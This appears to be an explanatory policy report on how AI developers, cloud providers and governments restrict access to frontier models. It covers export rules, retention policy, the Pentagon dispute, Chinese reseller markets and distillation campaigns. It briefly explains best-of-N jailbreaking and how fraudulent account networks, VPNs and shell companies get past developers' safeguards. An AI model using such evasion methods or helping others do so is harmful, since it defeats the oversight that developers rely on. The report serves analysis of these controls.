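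Shutting out only the foreign users would have been much harder. Anthropic would have needed the reseller and the integrator to pass along the citizenship and residence status of every lawyer with a login. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might also need controls on internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model. Otherwise, a foreign employee could use the model through these tools without an account.

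The letter's effect on cloud providers was less clear. An "is informed" notice is addressed to one company, and this one went to Anthropic. If AWS had kept running a restricted model on Bedrock, the letter alone might not have put AWS in breach, although AWS might have risked helping Anthropic break the order. Mayer Brown thought a broad reading of the letter could require licences for any AI service with foreign users. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with what these two models could do in a cyberattack.

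### China's draft

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

A Chinese developer would therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a Singapore data centre, but not to run it on servers in China and answer prompts from Singapore. A Singapore reseller could sell that access to anyone without involving Chinese export officials. BIS drew a similar line in its older opinions on cloud software. China has the advantage of stating its line in advance, whereas American companies have to weigh those opinions against a letter that contradicted them, which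 Commerce then withdrew without rejecting its reasoning.

### What rests on law and what on contract

For an AI model or chip from an American company, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

| What a reseller might do | Do US export or sanctions rules restrict it? |
| :--- | :--- |
| Sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company | Yes, the sale needs a licence |
| Rent out such chips to customers in China | Yes, at least in part, under the November 2026 rule and the conditions on some chip licences |
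| Pass on unpublished weights | Probably, if the general rules forbid the recipient or use |
| Pass on published weights | Only if sanctions apply |
| Sell hosted access to a sanctioned customer | Yes, under sanctions law |
| Sell hosted access to a customer that only the developer excludes | No, unless Commerce issues another order |

Sanctions are the firmest legal limit on hosted access because they can cover services as well as items. The sanctions on Iran covered SAP's cloud users there, for example, and the sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. But sanctions apply only to particular countries, people and companies.

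Most of the restrictions that developers choose to impose rest on contract alone, including Anthropic's rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported regions. If a reseller in Istanbul sold Claude access to the subsidiary of an ordinary Chinese retailer, it would break Anthropic's terms, assuming its own contract included them, but probably no American export rule. Reselling access without permission would also probably breach only the contract.

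## What cloud providers and integrators can see and enforce

Companies that buy Anthropic's models through a cloud provider still agree to Anthropic's terms. Suppose a software company builds its contract-review tool on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic", and anyone who uses them agrees to Anthropic's licence terms. These are nearly identical to the *Commercial Terms of Service* that Anthropic's direct customers accept. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on AWS to pass its conditions to the software company, just as Autodesk didn't rely on its resellers.

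The table compares four ways to buy Claude. The contract is similar for all four, but the companies that run the model and hold the records differ. The row on prompts covers Fable, the most capable version on general sale.

| | Direct from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google managed) | Microsoft Foundry |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Whose terms the customer accepts | Anthropic's | Anthropic's and AWS's | Anthropic's and Google's | Anthropic's and Microsoft's |
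| Do they include Anthropic's usage and region policies? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who holds prompts and answers | Anthropic | AWS | Google, perhaps also Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who can ask about identity and use | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic, with contact details from Microsoft |
| Who can cut the customer off | Anthropic | AWS directly, Anthropic by contract | Google directly, Anthropic by contract | Anthropic, and Microsoft through the connection it manages |

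Microsoft's column seems most similar to the direct column. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Microsoft's Azure servers, and only some of the less capable models run there. Fable runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft also gives Anthropic each customer's contact information and usage volume.

Anthropic's and Google's documents conflict on how Google customers' data is handled. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts that customers send through Google stay in Google's cloud. But Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* requires customers to agree to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. One of the two pages may be out of date. In June 2026 AWS also required Fable 5 customers to permit data sharing with the model's developer,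 but by November AWS's *Data retention* described that setting as obsolete and said that Anthropic receives no customer content.

Like AWS, Google sells a second version of Claude that Anthropic runs. A customer can therefore choose whether Anthropic or the cloud provider can read its prompts. Most customers who choose the cloud provider have ordinary reasons, such as an existing security approval, so Anthropic can infer little from the choice about who has something to hide.

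Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking its policies. On Bedrock, Anthropic can't read the prompts, so it has little chance of forming that belief by itself. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe the same limit on Google's equivalent service. AWS can see a violation and stop the next request, but it has less reason than Anthropic to care about a rule that only Anthropic made.

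### Who checks the customer

A know-your-customer check verifies a customer's identity and ownership before or during a sale. Under Anthropic's terms, customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the models. This lets Anthropic ask questions once it is suspicious, but doesn't commit anyone to checking a new customer before the first prompt.

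The cloud providers ask new customers for very little useful information. On Foundry, a customer accepts the marketplace terms and selects its industry from a list. On Google Cloud, someone must agree to a safety addendum and confirm that they have authority to bind their organisation before a project can use Fable. According to a reply on Google's community forum, *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, Google used to pass a request form to Anthropic, which decided whether to grant access.

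Anthropic's rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported regions can be hard to enforce through a cloud provider. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer opens an AWS account and starts using Claude on Bedrock. AWS has the subsidiary's billing details and perhaps years of correspondence, so it could probably find out who owns the subsidiary. But the retailer isn't under sanctions, and AWS may lawfully sell it computing services. Anthropic has a reason to refuse the subsidiary but may never have heard of it. The public terms don't make AWS responsible for checking ownership on Anthropic's behalf, though the private contract between the two companies might.

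A cloud provider that becomes suspicious of a customer can act without Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email the customer to ask how it uses Bedrock, and may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. AWS can therefore stop access while it waits for an answer, which is a better response to silence than the Commerce Department managed with some of its unverified companies in Hong Kong.

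### One account with many users

The integrator's customers are harder to see. Suppose 5,000 lawyers at 200 firms use the contract-review tool. If the integrator buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic receives all their prompts through one account and can't necessarily tell which came from the same person. If the integrator uses Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see the prompts.

Anthropic expressly allows customers to build products for their own users. Its commercial terms make these integrators responsible for everything that happens under their accounts but impose few specific duties on them.

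| What a developer might require of an integrator | What Anthropic's commercial terms provide |
| :--- | :--- |
| Users must follow the usage and region policies | Yes |
| The integrator must copy those policies into its users' contracts | No express duty |
| The integrator must warn users that answers may be false | Yes |
| The integrator must identify its users and keep records of them | No, though it must answer reasonable requests for information |
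| The integrator must report users who break the rules | No, only a compromised or attacked account |
| The integrator must not resell access | Yes, unless Anthropic approves |
| The integrator must cover other people's claims against Anthropic over users' misuse | Yes |

The first two rows differ because a lawyer who subscribes to the tool hasn't agreed to Anthropic's terms. The lawyer is bound only if the integrator puts equivalent conditions in its own contract. A careful integrator will do this because it is responsible for the result. Companies have less discretion with the US defence clauses because they must copy them.

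Anthropic is stricter about Claude for Work, the business version of its own chat product, and requires employers to tell their staff that its usage policy applies. Google Cloud's marketplace terms go further in another respect, requiring customers to ensure that their end users comply and to report unauthorised use promptly. But these reports go to Google and concern use of the marketplace, so they may not cover a lawyer who misuses a tool built on Claude.

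The integrator's promise to cover claims could be expensive, because it is exempt from the usual liability cap of one year's fees. The promise gives the integrator a good reason to prevent misuse that injures somebody who might sue, but much less reason to exclude a forbidden company that quietly uses the tool to review contracts, since that use harms nobody who would bring a claim.

Suspension is also a blunt sanction. If one of the 5,000 lawyers breaks the rules, Anthropic has the right to suspend the whole integrator, which would cut off the other 4,999. Both companies would lose money, so Anthropic will probably suspend an integrator only in serious cases or when the integrator refuses to help.

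The integrator could let Anthropic act more narrowly by sending a random code for each user with that user's prompts. Anthropic's direct interface has an optional field for this. If most of the suspicious prompts carried one code, Anthropic could ask the integrator to block that user without learning the person's name. The codes would be useless if the integrator assigned a new one for every request, and Anthropic couldn't use them to tell that users at different integrators were the same person.

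The ban on resale is hard to apply in borderline cases because Anthropic's commercial terms don't specify how much an integrator has to add. An integrator that adds a database of legal precedents has plainly built a product, but a website that passes its visitors' prompts to Claude unchanged adds very little, and its owner could still call it a product.

Integrators can also make a model more capable than the version its developer tested. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that developers can't predict everything others will build on their models. Tools and supporting software can improve performance cheaply, and some customers have data the developer will never see. The paper cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Claude's coding tool in 2025.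 It calls for developers to keep testing models before release, but also for governance of the finished systems and the clouds that run them. An end-use statement could therefore go out of date as the integrator's product improves.

### Why Anthropic wants to keep prompts

Many business customers have zero data retention arrangements, under which nobody stores their prompts or the answers after the model replies. On Bedrock, this is the norm for older Claude models. For example, AWS doesn't keep prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer's settings would allow it. An investigator who later suspected such a customer could find out how much it had used the model, but not what for.

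Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. It now requires all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days for models it designates as "covered", which include every version of Fable and Mythos. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the policy overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A filter that checks each prompt separately and then discards it can't detect this pattern. Nor can it detect an espionage campaign whose individual steps look like routine programming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes steal a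 business customer's credentials, which is hard to notice without a record of how that customer normally behaves.

Splitting logs among several companies weakens this kind of detection. Suppose an attacker sends 600 versions of a request, 200 each through Anthropic, AWS and Google, and each company investigates only when it sees 300 similar prompts. None would investigate, although a single log would have shown twice the threshold. The companies could exchange warnings without exchanging prompts, but they would need a way to tell that the three accounts belonged to one attacker.

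The cloud providers enforce the retention rule technically. On AWS, any request to Fable fails with an error unless the customer has turned on a setting that lets AWS store the data and have people review it. AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days. Automated systems examine it, and AWS staff may read what those systems flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the flagged traffic. Technical enforcement is more dependable than a flow-down clause because a customer can't use the model without meeting the condition.

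### The case for not keeping them

Customers had serious objections. Banks and law firms hold information that other people gave them in confidence, and many must follow rules about who may see it, such as those for privileged legal material. Some have to notify all their own customers and amend contracts before a new company may store those customers' data. A log of everyone's prompts is also an attractive target for thieves, and a court could order its holder to hand it over.

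InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected complaints from European companies that couldn't use Claude there because Anthropic, an American company, processes the data and no European data zone existed. One commenter said a large Dutch bank prohibited it for this reason. InfoQ contrasts this with OpenAI's models on Azure, which Microsoft runs itself and which European companies found easier to approve. The complaints were social media posts rather than a survey, but they show that Anthropic's control of the service, which helps it enforce its rules, can also make a customer refuse to buy.

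Large customers can often negotiate an exemption from monitoring. For most of its own models, Google stores prompts only if an automated check finds them suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement even from that. Such customers are presumably better known to Google and less likely to be fronts. But a criminal using a bank's stolen credentials would also be covered by the bank's exemption.

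The conflict affects only restrictions that depend on reading prompts, which checks on ownership and location don't. Even when its models run on Azure's servers and the prompts stay in Azure, Anthropic keeps account identifiers, usage figures and safety filter scores. Anthropic can use these to spot an account whose usage has suddenly grown tenfold or that triggers the filters every night. But somebody usually has to read the prompts to establish what the account was used for.

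Thirty days is short for that purpose. Microsoft reviewed seven years of sales before it reported its violations, and the Swiss grenades took eight years to turn up in Syria. If a hospital discovers in March that hackers broke into its network in January, the prompts the hackers used will normally be gone, unless an automated system had already flagged them or the law required Anthropic to keep them. The policy is suited to catching misuse while it is happening, but would seldom support the later checks that arms inspectors make.

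### Logs that the customer keeps

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The customer can store the logs of its traffic in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these logs for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs.

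Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention, on AWS until 31 December 2026. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

The arrangement should work well if the culprit is a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen key, because the customer is then a victim who wants to know and can match the prompts to a person more easily than Anthropic could. It works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the suspect. The Defense Department accepted a similar weakness when it let partner governments in war zones count their own missiles. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning or deletes the log.

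Eligibility therefore matters more than encryption. A bank with regulators and a reputation is a reasonable candidate to keep its own records, unlike a trading company registered last month. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also restricts the temporary exemption to a customer's own internal applications, keeps the real-time filters running, and reserves the right to withdraw the exemption after misuse.

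According to the same page, certain integrators can offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. This arrangement may need a know-your-customer check more than any other, because the integrator, one tier below Anthropic, would decide which users leave no record. If Anthropic allows this, the agreement should require the integrator to verify those users and keep their names, even though it doesn't keep their prompts.

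### Approved customers for Mythos

Anthropic sells its most capable model under rules somewhat like those of an arms licence. Claude Mythos 5.2, like the June version, is available only to partners Anthropic has approved, while anyone can buy Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Forrester, the first recipients of Mythos 5 were members of Anthropic's Glasswing security project, the US government and approved biology researchers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes similar limits on Mythos 5.1.

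This is equivalent to end-user approval in arms exports, where the seller considers who the applicant is and what it wants the item for, and can refuse before delivery. With ordinary accounts, Anthropic supplies almost everybody and looks for problems later. Approval also produces a short list of customers, which makes closer monitoring practical. Golden Sentry officers can similarly check every missile's serial number because there are few missiles.

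A related scheme, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, ties permission to monitoring. It lets verified customers use certain Opus and Sonnet models for security work. On Google Cloud, turning on this option puts that use under the same addendum as Fable, so Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. The addendum doesn't cover other use of the same models.

Approved customers can reach Mythos through some third parties. Microsoft Foundry lists Mythos 5.2, and Google's equivalent has listed Mythos 5.1, both with limited availability. On Foundry, Anthropic tells Mythos customers to sign in with temporary tokens from Microsoft's identity system instead of a fixed key. These tokens usually expire after about an hour, but like Anthropic's short-term keys, they don't stop a customer from relaying other people's requests.

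It is less clear whether an approved customer may build Mythos into a product. Anthropic's page on covered models says access is for approved partners, but not whether a partner's own customers count. If a security firm's staff use Mythos to test a client's network and send the client a report, the firm is the end user. If the client logs in and directs the model itself, the client becomes an end user that Anthropic never approved. The simplest rule would treat any organisation that can write prompts as an end user and require separate approval for each one.

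A seller's approval doesn't determine what the government will allow, as the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos showed. The seller's review, like a pre-licence check, can cover only the applicant's current plans.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department challenged Anthropic's right to restrict what an approved customer did with Claude. The military had received Claude partly through an integrator, the data-analysis company Palantir, which announced with Anthropic and AWS in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on its own platform. The Department also signed a direct agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million.

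Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to add wording to its AI contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

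The Department argued that it was responsible for obeying the law and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. Officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses, which law and Department policy already limited. They didn't want to negotiate exceptions with a company, or discover during an operation that a model would refuse a task.

Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons alone and a human had to remain involved. It also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to follow the law would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, the two restrictions had never obstructed a government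 mission.

Both positions have parallels in the arms trade. The United States regularly requires foreign armies to accept limits on how they use American weapons, so it can't object in principle to a supplier setting conditions on end use. But a government sets those limits under its own laws, while Anthropic is a private company that no voter chose. The Department has the stronger argument about who should decide, and Anthropic has the stronger one about whether "lawful" is an adequate limit.

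Palantir's role shows how little a developer may know about such a customer. In February The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. An administration official said that Anthropic had asked Palantir about it. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters, and wouldn't say whether anyone had used Claude in this one. Whichever account is right, Palantir and the military were much better placed than Anthropic to know what the model had done. Neither side produced public evidence that the military had broken the two restrictions, so the dispute is better evidence of whether a customer will accept a limit than of whether it would comply with one.

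OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Department that weekend, accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied more on controlling how it supplied the models. It said it would provide them only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. A filter can block a request without anyone having to prove a breach of contract. But it has to detect the forbidden use from the prompt, and a request to match two lists of names may look the same whether it is for a payroll check or a surveillance programme.

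The supply-chain designation also put pressure on integrators. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in Defense Department contracts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the President's order, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under another law. In June, Nextgov's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reported that the dispute was still affecting users at the National Security Agency.

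Civilian agencies may get a similar right to unrestricted use. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. The draft clause would take priority over the seller's commercial terms and make the contractor responsible for the companies whose models it uses.

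An integrator that signed such a clause while using Claude would have promised the agency any lawful use and promised Anthropic that it would comply with the usage policy. If the agency asked for a use that Anthropic forbids, the integrator would have to break one contract or replace the model. It would probably lose less by replacing the model, since a contractor can switch developers more easily than it can replace the federal government as a customer.

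## How restricted customers have obtained AI models

Anthropic wanted to keep the Defense Department as a customer, on certain conditions, but it won't sell to companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea on any terms. Even so, journalists and Anthropic have reported that Chinese companies used its models.

### The ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic banned companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, to stop Chinese companies from buying Claude through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the ban took effect immediately and covered customers who reached Claude through cloud services. No other major American AI company had such a rule.

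Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally force the companies they control to share data and work with intelligence agencies. The rule's estimated cost to Anthropic was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and an Anthropic executive accepted that competitors would probably win some of the business.

The Decoder doubted that the rule would matter much in China at first, because Chinese companies already had their own strong models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The reports from 2026 suggest that The Decoder underestimated the demand for Claude.

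### Ant Group and ByteDance

In July 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were still getting access to Claude. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) summarises the findings. The payments group Ant had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, through "workarounds". ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks (VPNs) that hid their location. Other companies bought access on Microsoft's Azure cloud through foreign subsidiaries. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names Ant and ByteDance.

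These cases and the resale market described below involve different failures of control.

| How the customer got access | Control that failed | Reported example |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Foreign subsidiary | Check on who owns the customer | Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore and elsewhere |
| Purchase through a cloud provider | The same check, which the cloud provider had less reason to make | Foreign subsidiaries buying on Azure |
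| Employees' personal accounts | Check on location | ByteDance's engineers |
| Unauthorised reseller | Ban on resale, and checks on who opened the account | Resellers in Beijing |

An ownership check would not have caught the ByteDance engineers. Their employer was paying, but Anthropic would have seen only individual subscribers. Anthropic may have had more information in the Azure cases, since Microsoft passes it customers' contact details. But a company's name is useful only if somebody looks up who owns the company, as Microsoft's own sales in Russia showed.

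The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In the statement The News International quotes, Anthropic describes its ban and its efforts to detect violations but doesn't mention Ant or ByteDance. The reports are credible evidence that these routes existed, but they don't include the number of users or whether the subsidiaries opened their accounts before or after the rule.

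### The resale market in China

Customers who can't open an account can pay someone who has one. In China, unauthorised resellers run servers, known there as transfer stations, that forward customers' requests to American models through accounts registered abroad. The resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026).

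The best-known figure about this market comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026. One occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. Even if the occupant counted correctly, the building isn't representative of offices across China, because Haidian is full of universities and technology companies.

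IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives a much larger figure, tens of thousands of resellers across China, but doesn't identify who counted them. IANS was summarising a South Korean newspaper's report, which drew on The Information, and it misdated an accusation Anthropic made in February. The figure may be right, but its sourcing is too weak to base an estimate on.

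The same article reports that as American companies tightened their controls, some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. These shell companies are the closest equivalent in AI to Pecos, which posed as a buyer for Guinea's defence ministry, and to the front companies that bought AI chips. The named customer exists on paper and has signed the terms, but the end users are its own undisclosed customers.

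Resold access also sells for about 10 percent of the official price, according to 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, a Korean newspaper column on The Information's report. A reseller that paid full price would lose about 90 cents on every dollar of use. Resellers must therefore either get access for much less, for example by abusing discounted or free accounts, or give customers something other than what they ordered.

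### Sales to Chinese companies that broke no rule

A week after the reports on Ant and ByteDance, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

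These sales were legal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explains that American rules don't broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of companies on that list. The sales also complied with the sellers' own policies. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can monitor them. OpenAI said "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" in a statement quoted by The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

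The sales were not diversion, because the sellers had approved the buyers. Suppose Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary buys GPT access from OpenAI and Claude access from an unauthorised reseller. Only the second purchase is diversion, even if the same engineer uses both models for the same task. A count of Chinese companies that use American AI would include both kinds of purchase, so it would be a poor measure of how well any seller enforces its rules.

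OpenAI's policy has a practical advantage because a company that can buy openly has less reason to hide behind a reseller, and the seller knows whose prompts it is monitoring. Anthropic is concerned that monitoring cannot prevent a government from demanding what a company has learned or built with the model. Monitoring also doesn't stop misuse before it begins. In June 2026 OpenAI cut off users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of using its models' answers to train a competitor. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same investigation, reports that OpenAI also told the US government. If OpenAI was right, this forbidden use of the model was diversion, even though the users were approved.

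Google told the Financial Times that its terms forbid such training and that geographic limits alone are easy to get around. This criticism of location checks is fair, but it applies equally to Google's own ban on service in mainland China if resellers can forward requests from there.

Anthropic's rule can keep Claude from Alibaba's subsidiary, but the subsidiary can still turn to OpenAI or Google for advanced American AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Financial Times that export controls would be the most effective way for Washington to stay ahead of China. If the same legal rule applied to all the developers, the more permissive ones would lose their sales advantage, but the rule alone would not stop resellers who already ignore the developers' terms.

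### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Developers worry most about customers who train a rival model on the answers they receive, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, so the method is legitimate in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba in a June 2026 letter to two US senators, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

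| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The alleged Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June 2026. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day for each account, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. Some accounts were no doubt much busier than others, but a limit on each account's use low enough to stop a campaign like this would also stop many legitimate customers.

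Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. It says the DeepSeek accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Many prompts, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, would have seemed harmless individually, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times and concentrated on a few valuable skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

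The laboratories obtained much of this access through resellers, according to Anthropic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. It spread the accounts across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms, so each company may have been unable to see the whole pattern. When Anthropic closed one account, a new one replaced it.

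Anthropic published no logs, so outsiders can't check its attributions. It also has an interest in the matter, since the laboratories are its competitors and it used the February accusation to argue for chip export restrictions. It sent the June letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The February account is specific, however. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases got confirmation from other companies. OpenAI's separate suspicion of users linked to Alibaba adds some support, though it may concern different people. The evidence of large, coordinated use is fairly good. Anthropic also claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on such copying, which is much harder to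 support with counts of exchanges. DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories accused in February, accounts for less than 1 percent of their combined exchanges.

There is also disagreement about how unusual such copying is, and Fortune (2026) asked at what point it becomes standard industry practice. That question matters less for controlling resale, because Anthropic had refused to serve these laboratories at all, so they would have been unapproved users whatever they did with the model's answers. Separately, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

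### Whether resellers deliver the advertised model

Two academic studies have tested what customers of third-party sellers receive. The first, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found 17 services that sold access on their own accounts, bypassed regional restrictions and didn't disclose where their answers came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration.

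Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on each of three of the services, for a total of 24 combinations. They sent each one a set of questions chosen to produce characteristic answers and compared the results with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely.

The researchers checked this method on services they had set up themselves, where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time, so if all 24 had been honest, they would have expected about one false alarm, far fewer than the 11 mismatches they found. At least four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and these do not look like frauds that saved the seller money.

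A model could pass the identity test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services but answered only about 37 percent of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent when the researchers bought it from Google. The sellers may have changed the instructions or settings, or used a different model for some requests.

The second study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It asked each service 25 factual questions per model, five times each, and compared the accuracy with that of the developer's own service. Accuracy differed for at least one model at seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. At one of the cheaper services, Claude Opus 5 was right 70 percent of the time, compared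 with 99 percent on the developer's service.

If price made no difference, a gap that large between cheap and expensive services would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive but not firm. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag.

A service that passed the researchers' test may still have been substituting models. In a simulation, they replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper OpenAI model, and the test detected the substitution only 4 percent of the time. When they replaced every answer, it detected the substitution every time. They also found that five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the developer did for identical requests. Account records at one of these services showed that the customer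 paid for the extra units.

Neither study covers the market that The Information described. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Claude. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and some of those services may have had the developers' permission. But if Beijing's resellers also commonly sell cheaper models under Claude's name, some of their customers never reach Claude. Counting everyone who buys from a reseller would then overstate how many people had got around Anthropic's restriction.

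### Account closures and the action in China

After the February accusations, Anthropic said it had built new systems to detect coordinated accounts and was sharing technical evidence with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It also strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it said fraudsters exploited most. By July it required users to verify their identity, blocked payments from Chinese banks and was trying to shut out the transfer stations.

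There is little sign that these measures stopped large campaigns. The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after the February announcement and involved slightly more accounts than the three earlier ones combined. Anthropic may have found more accounts because its detection had improved. It gave no dates for the earlier campaigns, so outsiders cannot compare the campaigns' daily volume.

The resellers' move towards shell companies is weak evidence that the controls had some effect. Setting up a company and negotiating a business contract takes more effort than opening a personal account, so resellers would have little reason to do it if personal accounts still worked well. But if Claude access really sold for a tenth of the official price in October, the extra effort had not made access expensive.

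Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue the resellers and calls their sales illegal. Export law is probably not the best tool, because its coverage of hosted access is doubtful. Opening accounts under false identities might break fraud laws, but American prosecutors would struggle to reach a seller in Beijing.

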